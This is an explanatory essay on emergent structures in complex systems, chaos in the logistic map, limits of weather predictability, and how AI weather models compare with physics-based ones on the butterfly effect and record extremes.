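# Emergent structures in complex systems and the limits of generalising about them: chaos, fractals and critical points

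## Complex systems, emergent structures and what it means to predict them

A complex system consists of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is not a simple sum of what each does alone. Examples include the atmosphere, ecosystems, financial markets and brains. Such systems often show emergent structures, which are patterns of the whole that no part has by itself and that one can describe without tracking every part. A tornado, for example, is an emergent structure of air and water molecules. Researchers in many fields study how simple rules, repeated many times or applied to many parts, produce such structures, and how far anyone can predict them. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, finds no consensus on the definition of emergence and adopts novelty as its working criterion, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. The shine of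 gold is emergent in this sense because a single gold atom does not shine, while mass and volume are not, because they merely add up across the parts.

### States, rules and averages

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, treat a theory as a space of possible states and an update rule that leads from each state to the next. The state is everything one must know about the system now to apply the rule. For a pendulum, it is the angle and the speed. The rule can be deterministic or involve chance.

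A rule is linear if the effect of two pushes together equals the sum of their separate effects. Most rules of interest are nonlinear, so studying the parts one at a time and adding the results gives the wrong answer. An attractor is the state or set of states towards which a system settles. For example, a pendulum with friction comes to rest hanging straight down from almost any start, so that resting state is its attractor. An attractor can also be a cycle that repeats forever. A control parameter is a quantity, such as temperature, that is set from outside the system and can change the kind of behaviour the system shows. Cooling water past its freezing point, for example, can turn it from liquid to solid.

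Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with a few averaged ones. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and an engineer describes it by its temperature, pressure and density. Under Carroll and Parola's exact condition, a coarse-grained theory is good if running a detailed state forward and then averaging it gives, at least approximately, the same result as averaging it first and then running the averages forward by their own rule. Such a theory is not guaranteed to exist, because discarding information usually ruins prediction.

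A neural network fits the same scheme. It is a long chain of arithmetic in which each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. Engineers usually start with random weights and choose a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match a set of training examples. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes language models as networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word; their loss is high when they gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it: w ← w − η∇L(w), where w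 stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times. During training, the weights are the state, the formula is the update rule and η is a control parameter. The result is a learned system, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training on data.

### A fluid from a simple rule

The lattice gas is about the simplest system in which a familiar structure appears. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff (1999), in *Simple Lessons from Complexity*, describe it as a square dance. The particles sit on the sites of a flat grid, where every site has six equally distant neighbours. Each particle has an arrow pointing to one of these neighbours. All particles have the same mass and speed, and no two on the same site may have the same arrow.

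The update alternates between two half-steps. In one, every particle moves one site along its arrow. In the other, the particles on each site collide. If their arrows add up to zero, they all turn by 60 degrees; otherwise they stay the same. So two particles that meet head on leave in opposite directions along a different axis, and three that arrive 120 degrees apart leave along the three directions that were free. Collisions don't create or destroy particles, and they preserve momentum because arrows that summed to zero still do after the turn. The rule is nonlinear, since whether a particle turns depends on which others are there.

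With thousands of particles and thousands of steps, and some averaging to smooth out the noise, the pattern of motion is that of a fluid. Wolfram (1986), in *Cellular Automaton Fluids 1*, derived the equations for the averages, as Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau did in the same year. When the density ρ is nearly constant, the average velocity u obeys

∂u/∂t + g(ρ)(u·∇)u = −∇P + ν∇²u

which is very nearly the Navier–Stokes equation, the standard equation of viscous flow. The left side describes how the velocity of the fluid changes as it moves along. The right side has the push of the pressure P and the drag of the viscosity ν, a number for how thick the fluid is. No single particle has a pressure or a viscosity.

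Fluid flow also arises from the motion of particles in a real gas, but this is much harder to prove. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a proof that starts from Newton's laws for atoms and goes through Boltzmann's statistical theory of gases. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025) derives the fluid equations in this way for colliding hard spheres.

One could change much of the lattice rule and still get a fluid. Wolfram's derivation allows extra collisions, for instance among three particles that meet asymmetrically, which change the viscosity but not the form of the equation. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff trace the form to three ingredients: particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve particles and momentum, and no direction is special. They add that physics could hardly exist if large-scale results were sensitive to every microscopic choice, a condition they loosely call "model chaos".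 Anyone modelling a bulldozer would then have to model its quarks correctly.

Some details do matter, though, including the shape of the grid. Boghosian recounts in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* that Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau built a version of the model on a square grid in the 1970s. It conserved everything it should, but it did not behave like a proper fluid, because the drag on an obstacle depended on the obstacle's orientation relative to the grid. The viscous term contains a four-index array of coefficients that has the symmetry of the grid. In two dimensions, if a 60-degree rotation leaves such an array unchanged, then every rotation does, but a 90-degree rotation does not guarantee this. No one used the six-direction grid, which has the 60-degree symmetry, until thirteen years later.

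The three-particle collision is another detail that matters. With head-on collisions alone, momentum would be conserved separately along each of the grid's three axes, giving one more conserved quantity than a real fluid has. Even with both kinds of collision, the factor g(ρ) should equal 1 but does not, because the grid defines a state of rest. Rescaling velocity and pressure can correct this for incompressible flow. So "the details hardly matter" holds for details that leave the conservation laws and symmetries intact.

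Lattice gases were used heavily as a practical tool for about five years. Boghosian reports that in the early 1990s most people who simulated simple fluids switched to computing the average particle populations directly, which gave much less noisy results.

### What people mean by "emergent"

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule for the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means running the rule step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly for a long time under this rule. The only known way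 to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, and after 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau stresses that the need to simulate does not come from human limitations, because even a perfect calculator would have to go through the steps, though faster than we can.

That last point holds only if there is no shortcut, and Bedau concedes having no proof of this for the R pentomino. The definition also includes many states that nobody would find interesting. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain therefore proposes that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that they have a description shorter than the full list of details.

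Physicists more often use "emergence" to mean the appearance of new variables in which the behaviour becomes simple. The usual reference is *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), which accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denies that one can therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Its opening example is the ammonia molecule. Chemists draw it as a pyramid with a negative nitrogen atom at the top, yet quantum mechanics forbids any unchanging state to be lopsided in this way. The drawing is compatible with this because the pyramid turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. The heavier molecule hydrogen phosphide does so at a tenth of that rate, and nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride doing it at all. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about forty atoms, keeps its handedness permanently. The same laws govern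 all these molecules, but at some point in the series, which way round a molecule is becomes a lasting fact that chemists have to take into account.

Anderson also doubts that "the fundamental laws and a computer" would yield such behaviour, since a shape is sharply definable only for infinitely many particles. This seems to conflate simulating an object with finding a way to describe it. A computer can simulate a finite object without the infinite limit, but the simulation would not supply the idea of describing its output by a shape. Anderson's history is persuasive on this second point, because physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it. Krakauer and colleagues base their test for emergence in language models on the same notion of a shorter description that still predicts.

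Something can be emergent in Anderson's sense but not in Bedau's, and vice versa. The form of the flow equation is a model case of Anderson's new variables, but Wolfram obtained it by algebra, so it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. The final size of the R pentomino is weakly emergent, but it is not an example of Anderson's new variables.

Strong emergence is a far more radical idea. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if no one could deduce the truths about it from lower-level truths, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. On this view, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about twenty-five years old. Carroll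 and Parola object that if consciousness were strongly emergent, quantum theory would have to be wrong about the electrons in a brain.

The objection applies to only part of Chalmers's position. Chalmers separates emergent qualities, such as what an experience feels like, from emergent behaviour, where particles move differently because of the whole they belong to. If only the qualities are emergent, the electrons behave just as physics predicts. Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence for emergent behaviour and suggests that quantum measurement is the most likely place to find it. Unless such evidence turns up, anyone who wants to predict what a system will do can ignore strong emergence, as most scientists do. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists almost always use "emergence" to mean something that the parts and their interactions fully explain.

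### What there is to predict

Whether a complex system is predictable depends on what one wants to predict. Trajectory prediction means predicting the system's exact state at a given time. Statistical prediction means predicting how often each kind of state will occur, but not when. One can also predict only whether the system will settle down, repeat itself or stay irregular, and at which value of a control parameter it will switch from one of these behaviours to another.

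In the lattice gas, the trajectory is the position and arrow of every particle. The rule is deterministic, so a computer that has the exact starting state can calculate the trajectory, and with reversible collision rules it can also run the gas backwards. Without complete knowledge of the state, the prediction soon fails because collisions scramble the arrangement. Wolfram's equations describe the probability of finding a particle with a given arrow at a given place. The kind of behaviour is, for example, whether a stream past an obstacle stays smooth or becomes turbulent, which depends on the speed of the flow, the size of the obstacle and the viscosity.

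Bedau describes a computer model of biology, made by Norman Packard, in which agents search for resources, reproduce and mutate. Nobody can say in advance which strategies will win, but the mutation rate, a control parameter, determines what sort of gene pool there will be. The transition lies in a band between roughly one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Well below this band, the population tends to stay fixed on one strategy, and well above it the strategies are disordered and keep changing. Populations are fittest at rates around just below the transition.

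Predicting what kind of behaviour a system will show can be easier or harder than predicting its exact trajectory. It is easier for weather, where nobody can predict the date of a storm next winter, but winter will still be colder than summer. In the Game of Life, a computer can work out exactly how any finite pattern evolves for as many steps as time allows, and by running many random starts one can measure how often they quickly produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. But no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise.

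Goldenfeld and Kadanoff point out that sudden large jumps are common in turbulent flows and in markets, and that their sizes often follow an exponential curve rather than the bell curve people assume. A jump of six standard deviations has a chance of about one in a billion under a bell curve, but 0.0025, or one in four hundred, under an exponential. Someone who fitted a bell curve to a short record with no large jumps would therefore badly underestimate the chance of the jumps that do the damage.

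### Claims about all complex systems

Some people claim that nobody can simulate complex systems, while others claim that enough computing power will simulate any of them. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing what the simulation is meant to predict. For example, a lattice gas reproduces the flow of a fluid but gets the path of every real molecule wrong, so whether it succeeds depends on which of these it is meant to predict.

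The optimistic claim resembles Chalmers's argument that an ideal reasoner with a complete catalogue of the physical facts and the facts about consciousness could deduce all the rest, including biology and economics. But that reasoner is given the facts and has unlimited time, and real researchers have neither advantage. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff describe how some computational biologists in the 1990s tried to simulate proteins by following every small part of the molecule. Their computers spent most of the effort on little groups of atoms wiggling back and forth, and nothing of biological interest happened in the time they could simulate. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff therefore advise choosing the level of description that suits the question. Computers have improved enormously since then, but this advice does not depend on their speed.

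Goldenfeld and Kadanoff reject a third claim, that complex systems obey common laws whatever they consist of: "Apparently there are no general laws for complexity." They think each complex system is different, and that researchers can carry lessons from one to another but must apply them with judgement. They reach this conclusion at the end of a three-page essay that offers examples but no systematic comparison. The conclusion is also slightly at odds with the essay's best example, in which a lattice gas behaves like water because very different collections of particles share one flow equation. Goldenfeld and Kadanoff would presumably answer that this is a law only of fluids. They attribute it to a convenient gap between the scale of the molecules and the scale of the flow, and warn that biological and economic systems may have no such gap.

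## Chaos: how a simple repeated rule becomes unpredictable, and how far ahead weather can be forecast

A lattice gas needs thousands of particles before it flows like a fluid. Chaos, meaning deterministic and bounded behaviour in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, needs only one number and a short formula. The standard example is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May popularised in 1976 as a crude model of an animal population:

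x' = r x (1 − x)

Here x is this year's population as a share of the most the habitat could hold, and x' is next year's. The growth rate r is the control parameter. A small population multiplies by almost r each year, while the factor (1 − x) represents starvation as numbers rise. For r between 0 and 4, x stays between 0 and 1. The map is not a complex system, because it has no interacting parts, but much of its behaviour also appears in complex systems.

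### From a steady population to chaos

A fixed point is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Setting x' = x gives x = 0 and, for r above 1, x* = 1 − 1/r. Whether the population settles at x* depends on whether small deviations from it shrink or grow. Each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the curve at x*, which is r(1 − 2x*) = 2 − r. At r = 2.8 the slope is −0.8, so a population slightly above x* lands slightly below it the next year, a fifth closer, and the swings die away. At r = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, so each small swing is larger than the last. The change happens at r = 3, where the slope is −1. The fixed point still exists above 3, but a population that starts slightly off it moves further away.

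The swings cannot grow for ever, because the curve bends over. They settle into a cycle of two values, which at r = 3.3 are 0.479 and 0.824. The same test applies to the cycle, using the product of the slopes at its two values. This product is 4 + 2r − r², which equals 1 at r = 3 and falls to −1 at r = 1 + √6, or about 3.449, where a cycle of four replaces the cycle of two. A cycle of eight follows at 3.544 and one of sixteen at 3.564. The doublings continue at ever smaller increases in r, and infinitely many occur before r reaches about 3.570.

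| Length of the new cycle | r where it appears | Gap since the last doubling | Previous gap ÷ this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00000 | | |
| 4 | 3.44949 | 0.44949 | |
| 8 | 3.54409 | 0.09460 | 4.751 |
| 16 | 3.56441 | 0.02032 | 4.656 |
| 32 | 3.56876 | 0.00435 | 4.668 |
| 64 | 3.56969 | 0.00093 | 4.669 |

Above r = 3.570 the motion is chaotic at many values of r, but not all. At r = 1 + √8, about 3.828, a stable cycle of three values replaces the chaos. At r = 3.83, for example, nearly every starting value ends up repeating 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. As r rises further, the cycle doubles to six values, then twelve and so on, and soon after 3.85 chaos again covers the same range of values as before. There are infinitely many of these windows, or ranges of r with a stable cycle, and at least one lies between any two values of r in the chaotic range. Most are far too narrow to see on a graph.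 Someone who knows r to only a few decimals can therefore find it hard to predict even whether the motion will be chaotic or settle into a cycle.

### Feigenbaum's constant

The ratios in the last column approach 4.6692…, a number the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found in the 1970s. The same number appears in some other maps. For example, the rule x' = r sin(πx) also becomes chaotic through repeated period doubling, and the gaps between its doublings shrink by the same factor in the limit. Feigenbaum explained this with renormalisation, a technique from the physics of critical points. Here it means comparing the map with a rescaled copy of the map applied twice.

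The constant holds for smooth maps with a single quadratic peak, meaning that the curve looks like a parabola near the top. The parameter values at which the doublings occur differ between maps, and the sine map has its first two at about 0.720 and 0.833. If the top is flatter, like x⁴ instead of x², the ratio also changes, to about 7.28.

Real fluids come close to the constant too. Libchaber, Laroche and Fauve (1982) heated a small cell of mercury from below and recorded how the temperature oscillated as they turned up the heat. They saw four doublings, and the gaps between them shrank by a factor of 4.4 ± 0.1. This is below 4.669, but the constant is the limit for infinitely many doublings, and they had only the first few. A fluid can behave like a one-number map because friction damps nearly all of its possible motions, leaving it close to one-dimensional near the transition. Someone who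 knew the constant would have to measure the first two doublings, but could then estimate the third without knowing any fluid mechanics. The law can be this accurate because it covers a much narrower class of systems than a claim like "complex systems behave alike".

### Errors that double

Suppose r = 4 and two populations start at 0.300 and 0.301. After eight years, the first is at 0.448 and the second at 0.719. The gap between them grows unevenly. It rises from 0.001 to 0.0044 in two years, then drops to 0.0012 in the third, because both populations were near x = 0.5, where the curve is almost flat and brings nearby values closer together. After that it grows every year and reaches 0.27, close to the 0.256 that eight exact doublings would have given.

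The Lyapunov exponent λ turns this into a number. It is the average, along an orbit (the sequence of values that the rule produces), of the logarithm of the slope's size:

λ = average of ln |r(1 − 2x)|

A small error changes on average by a factor of e^λ per step. At r = 2.8, where the population settles at the fixed point, λ = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22, so errors shrink. At r = 4, λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so they double.

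A change of variable shows why the factor is exactly two. If x = sin²θ, the rule gives x' = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. If the angle is written in binary as a fraction of a half-turn, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left and drops the one in front. Each step of a forecast therefore uses up one binary digit of the starting measurement, and the forecast fails once those digits run out.

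Because 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁵ grows to the size of the whole range in about 50 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by twenty. In practice, chaos means that the precision needed rises exponentially with the length of the forecast, though in this map it is always finite.

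What stays predictable is how often each value occurs. Doubling an evenly spread set of angles leaves it evenly spread, and translating this back into x gives the invariant density:

ρ(x) = 1 / (π √(x(1 − x)))

One can calculate from it that the population spends 20.5 per cent of its time below 0.1, another 20.5 per cent above 0.9, and only 6.4 per cent between 0.45 and 0.55. These percentages don't hold for some starting values, such as x = 0.75, which the rule maps to itself, but a starting value chosen at random has zero probability of being one of them. So a forecaster with a rough measurement cannot predict the population in year 100, but can give the exact probability that it will fall within a given range.

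### Whether to trust a computed orbit

Few chaotic maps have a density with a known formula, so researchers usually estimate it from a long computer run. This method looks unsound because a computer rounds every result to about sixteen digits, and after about 50 steps the computed orbit no longer follows the true orbit from the same start.

Shadowing can justify the procedure. An orbit shadows a computed one if it obeys the rule exactly and stays close to the computed one, though it starts from a slightly different place. Tracing the map backwards from a true point at the end of the computed run can produce such an orbit, if each step takes whichever of the two possible previous values is nearer to the computed one. Errors that double going forwards halve going backwards, so the rounding errors stay small. The argument fails near x = 0.5, where the slope is close to zero and backward steps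 magnify errors, so each case needs checking. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987) checked r = 3.8 with a start of 0.4, and proved that a true orbit stays within 10⁻⁸ of the computed one for ten million steps.

Shadowing does not guarantee that the true orbit is typical. If a programmer enters the doubling rule directly, as t' = 2t with any whole part dropped, the computer removes one binary digit per step without rounding, and after fifty-odd steps every value is zero. That orbit is exact, but it is useless as a guide to the orbits from almost all other starting values. Shadowing can also fail completely. Dawson, Grebogi, Sauer and Yorke (1994) described chaotic systems of several variables in which true orbits stay near computed ones only briefly.

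### When the rule itself is wrong

In practice, the forecaster's rule is slightly wrong too, not just the starting value. If the true r is 4 − 10⁻⁹ and the forecaster uses 4, the first step is off by up to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That error doubles like any other, so the forecast is worthless after about 32 steps even if the starting value was measured perfectly.

Unlike an error in the starting value, an error in the model can also make the long-run statistics wrong. At r = 3.8282, just below the period-3 window, the population is chaotic. At r = 3.8285, it settles into a repeating cycle of three values. A forecaster who used one of these values of r when the other was correct would mispredict both the population at particular times and the long-run odds of each population size.

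In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014) used an example of this kind to make an argument about science in general. They took the logistic map as the model and a very slightly different map as the truth, started both with the same cloud of points and compared how the clouds evolved. Soon the model gave high probability to regions where the true cloud had few points. They concluded that even the slightest error in the structure of a nonlinear model compromises the probabilities that people would want to use for decisions. Erica Thompson had named this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Their main target was a set of detailed local climate projections for Britain.

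The philosophers Goodwin and Winsberg replied that this argument draws too strong a conclusion from too little evidence, and *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) examined the mathematics in more detail. A chaotic system magnifies almost every small error in its starting state, at a measurable rate. Nobody has shown that almost every small error in a model does comparable damage, and one chosen pair of maps cannot show it. Defenders of the hawkmoth effect appeal to theorems about "structural instability", which concern whether the orbits of two systems match exactly over infinite time. These theorems don't establish how large the differences are or how soon they matter.

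The replies seem right about the general claim, because the period-3 window proves only that a tiny model error can ruin statistical prediction, not that it usually does. A model may also predict a global average correctly while getting a county's rainfall wrong. Frigg and colleagues are still right that running a model from many starting conditions does not reveal errors that all the runs share.

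### Weather and the two-week limit

Weather is the best-measured case of chaos because forecasters check their predictions against the outcome every day. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave numbers to three decimal places, although the computer had stored six. Within two simulated months, the new run looked nothing like the old one. Lorenz's 1963 paper reduced the problem to three equations for a fluid heated from below, and the states they describe settle onto a fractal attractor.

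In those three equations, as in the logistic map, small errors grow at a rate that does not depend on their size. Each tenfold improvement in measurement buys the same extra time, so there is no date beyond which forecasting is impossible in principle. Lorenz's paper of 1969 reached a much stronger conclusion, because it allowed for many scales of motion, and small eddies live faster than large ones. Suppose an error at one scale takes time T to spoil the next scale up, twice as large, and that this time shrinks with the two-thirds power of the size, as in the standard theory of turbulence. An error that starts at an infinitely small scale then reaches the largest after

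T (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7 T

where T is the time for the last and slowest stage. The sum is finite. Halving the error at the start removes only the shortest remaining stage, so each improvement buys less than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed limit. Meteorologists sometimes call this the "real" butterfly effect, to keep it apart from ordinary sensitivity.

The estimate that weather can be forecast about two weeks ahead is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. Vonich and Hakim add that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the process by which storms draw energy from temperature differences, and that Lorenz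 later accepted this criticism. Better models have changed the two-week figure surprisingly little. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the atmosphere's starting state ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In other simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

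Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured the limit in ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They ran sets of five forecasts with slightly different starting states, and reduced the differences from today's real uncertainty to a thousandth of it. Down to about a tenth, each reduction extended the forecast horizon by the same amount, as in the logistic map. Below that, smaller errors grew faster, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Tiny errors first disrupt thunderstorms and other convective clouds, within 6 to 12 hours. The disturbance then spreads through waves in the air until it reaches the large weather systems.

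The exact number depends on how much error one tolerates, and all the runs began on one day in June 2021. But the bend in the curve matters in practice because today's measurement errors are about ten times too large for the butterfly effect to dominate, so reducing them still extends forecasts at the full rate.

### AI models that lack the butterfly effect

All of this evidence comes from simulation, since nobody can rerun the real atmosphere without one small disturbance. This became a problem when AI weather models appeared, because they did not show the butterfly effect. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and outputs the state some hours later, usually between 6 and 24. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast. Most of these networks were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of past weather that combines observations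 with a physics-based model. AI models now rival or beat physics-based models on most standard measures.

Selz and Craig introduced the same tiny differences into the starting conditions of six machine-learning weather models. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, errors grew at one constant rate however small they were, which would mean that good enough measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast and some others showed fast early growth and a limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, but only because of rounding noise that was larger than the differences under test. These errors did not start where it was raining, and for two of the models they vanished when Selz and Craig ran the calculation on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

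These models are still chaotic in the ordinary sense, but they lack the faster error growth at small scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that coarse-graining the training data removes it. ERA5 doesn't contain individual thunderstorms, and data taken only every 24 hours miss the fast stages of error growth. They tested this on Lorenz 96, an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, by training twelve networks of identical design on data of varying completeness. The networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. Those trained on the complete data had something very like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about eight times smaller in the coarse network than in the true system.

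This result is odd because the network forecast better after learning a less faithful version of the system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that such a network learns the average influence of the small scales without inheriting their errors. They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0, and only the 1-hour version showed butterfly-like growth of errors. The Pangu evidence is weaker than the Lorenz 96 evidence because a 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to accumulate. In Lorenz 96, researchers can compare networks that have the same time step but different variables, and so separate the effect of the small scales from the effect of running the network more often.

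Selz and Craig blame a different property of the data. Each state in ERA5 is off by the full uncertainty of the observations, a thousand times the differences they tested, so a network has no examples from which to learn how tiny errors grow. But coarse training data also removed the effect in Lorenz 96, which involves no observations, and this favours Hassanzadeh's account. The gap does not seem to matter for everyday forecasts, because real starting errors are much larger than the ones tested.

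### Forecasts of a month, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim draw a bolder conclusion, that the two-week limit may be wrong. They used gradient descent to adjust the starting state given to GraphCast, leaving the network's weights unchanged. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they tuned that state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. The corrections were no larger than ordinary measurement errors. The forecast error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and no case failed. In 61 cases they tuned the state over windows of up to 32 days. Those forecasts had practically useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33.

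They reason that if small-scale errors wiped out large weather patterns in two weeks, no starting state in such a coarse model should follow the real atmosphere for a month. So the small scales may affect the large ones only weakly, and the model's lack of a butterfly effect may not be a defect.

The result is less surprising than it sounds because the run was tuned with hindsight. Someone who has watched the logistic map for 50 steps at r = 4 can work out the starting value to about fifteen digits. A run from that value will reproduce those 50 steps but won't help predict step 60. The tuned GraphCast run is similar to a shadowing orbit, in that it is a path of the model that stays close to the path of the real weather and can be found only by knowing what the weather did. On day 15, the runs with the longer windows were about as accurate as an ordinary forecast on day 5.

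The tuning also corrected for GraphCast's own faults, since the tuned states cut the four-day error by 62 per cent in GraphCast but only 21 per cent when Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather. The improvement in Pangu-Weather suggests that some of the gain came from a better picture of the atmosphere. On average, the corrections also strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. The tuning was more than trivial curve fitting, because the starting state had only 1.6 per cent as many adjustable numbers as the forecast had values to match, although this ratio overstates the difficulty because neighbouring values in a weather map are strongly correlated. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow a month of real weather from a tuned starting state, but forecasting a month ahead would require finding such a state in real time, which Vonich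 and Hakim say remains an open problem.

### Hurricanes and broken records

Within the two-week horizon, forecasts are improving fast. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's account of a paper published in *Nature* that August, reports that its model's three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's path and strength are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the past rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about a decade. The comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024. The model uses a 28 km grid, far coarser than those of the specialised models that forecasters had thought necessary for predicting storm strength, and Google DeepMind does not fully know why this is enough. The company trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms.

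That extra training probably matters. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts describe a persistent tendency of AI models to underestimate the strength of storms.

For 2026 the model produces 1,000 forecasts per storm, up from 50 the year before. Such a set, called an ensemble, is the usual way to turn an unpredictable trajectory into a statistical prediction. If 300 of the 1,000 forecasts show the storm striking a coast, the forecast chance is 30 per cent.

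AI weather models may fail on weather more extreme than any in their training data, whereas the equations of physics apply even to unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) seemed to confirm this concern. It covered every case in 2020 in which a place broke its record for heat, cold or wind for that month, including more than 160,000 heat records. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had mostly been more accurate than the European Centre's main physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the error grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

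By October the finding looked much narrower. All three AI models give a single forecast and were trained to keep its typical error small. GraphCast minimised the squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather minimised the absolute error, which favours the median. If 30, 34 and 38 degrees are equally likely tomorrow, the average and the median are both 34, and a model that predicts 34 will miss a record of 38 even if it has learned the odds correctly. The physics-based model instead simulates one possible future, which may include the extreme.

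*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared AI ensembles with physics-based ensembles, using record heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble by 24 per cent on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the same level, but its Brier score was still worse. WeatherNext 2 kept a smaller advantage when the forecasts were checked against weather station measurements.

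Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and found them better on heat and cold records at every range from two to ten days. On wind records, three of the four did better when a record was only just broken, but two of those three were no longer better at longer ranges when the margin was larger. The fourth was worse throughout. Even single AI forecasts look better once every model is recalibrated in the same way. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) did this and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative about extremes in most settings.

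So the claim that physics-based models do better on unprecedented weather no longer holds in general, although the new evidence is limited. Both ensemble studies cover one year. Rankings sometimes reverse when researchers change the dataset they treat as the truth. Against ERA5, Wessel and colleagues found the AI models slightly worse on heat records at three days. Van Velthoven and colleagues calculate that about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records at two days came from places where no record fell, because it raised fewer false alarms. That is useful, but people worry more about whether AI models can predict the records that do fall. And a heatwave that is new to London may resemble one from elsewhere in the network's training data. These tests show that AI models can forecast weather beyond local records, but not how well they would forecast weather that has no precedent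 anywhere.

### Weather and climate

Climate is the statistics of weather over decades. It is related to weather roughly as the invariant density is related to a single orbit, with the changing amount of carbon dioxide corresponding to r. Lowering r from 4 to 3.9 in the logistic map caps the population at 0.975, whatever its starting value. Similarly, more carbon dioxide changes the odds of a hot July without determining the temperature on any particular day. The two-week limit on weather forecasts therefore doesn't rule out projecting the climate of 2080.

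The comparison has limits. The oceans and ice sheets change slowly, so the climate of the next decade still depends partly on their present state. A density also doesn't have to respond smoothly to a change in a control parameter, as the period-3 window shows. Climate models mostly do respond smoothly, presumably because they average over many motions, but nobody has proved that the real climate must do so.

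Model error is also more dangerous in climate projection than in weather forecasting. Forecasters find out within days if a weather model is bad and can correct it thousands of times, but a projection for 2080 can be tested against the outcome only once, after people have made decisions based on it. Modellers can check their models against past climate, but the future will include conditions that did not occur in the past.

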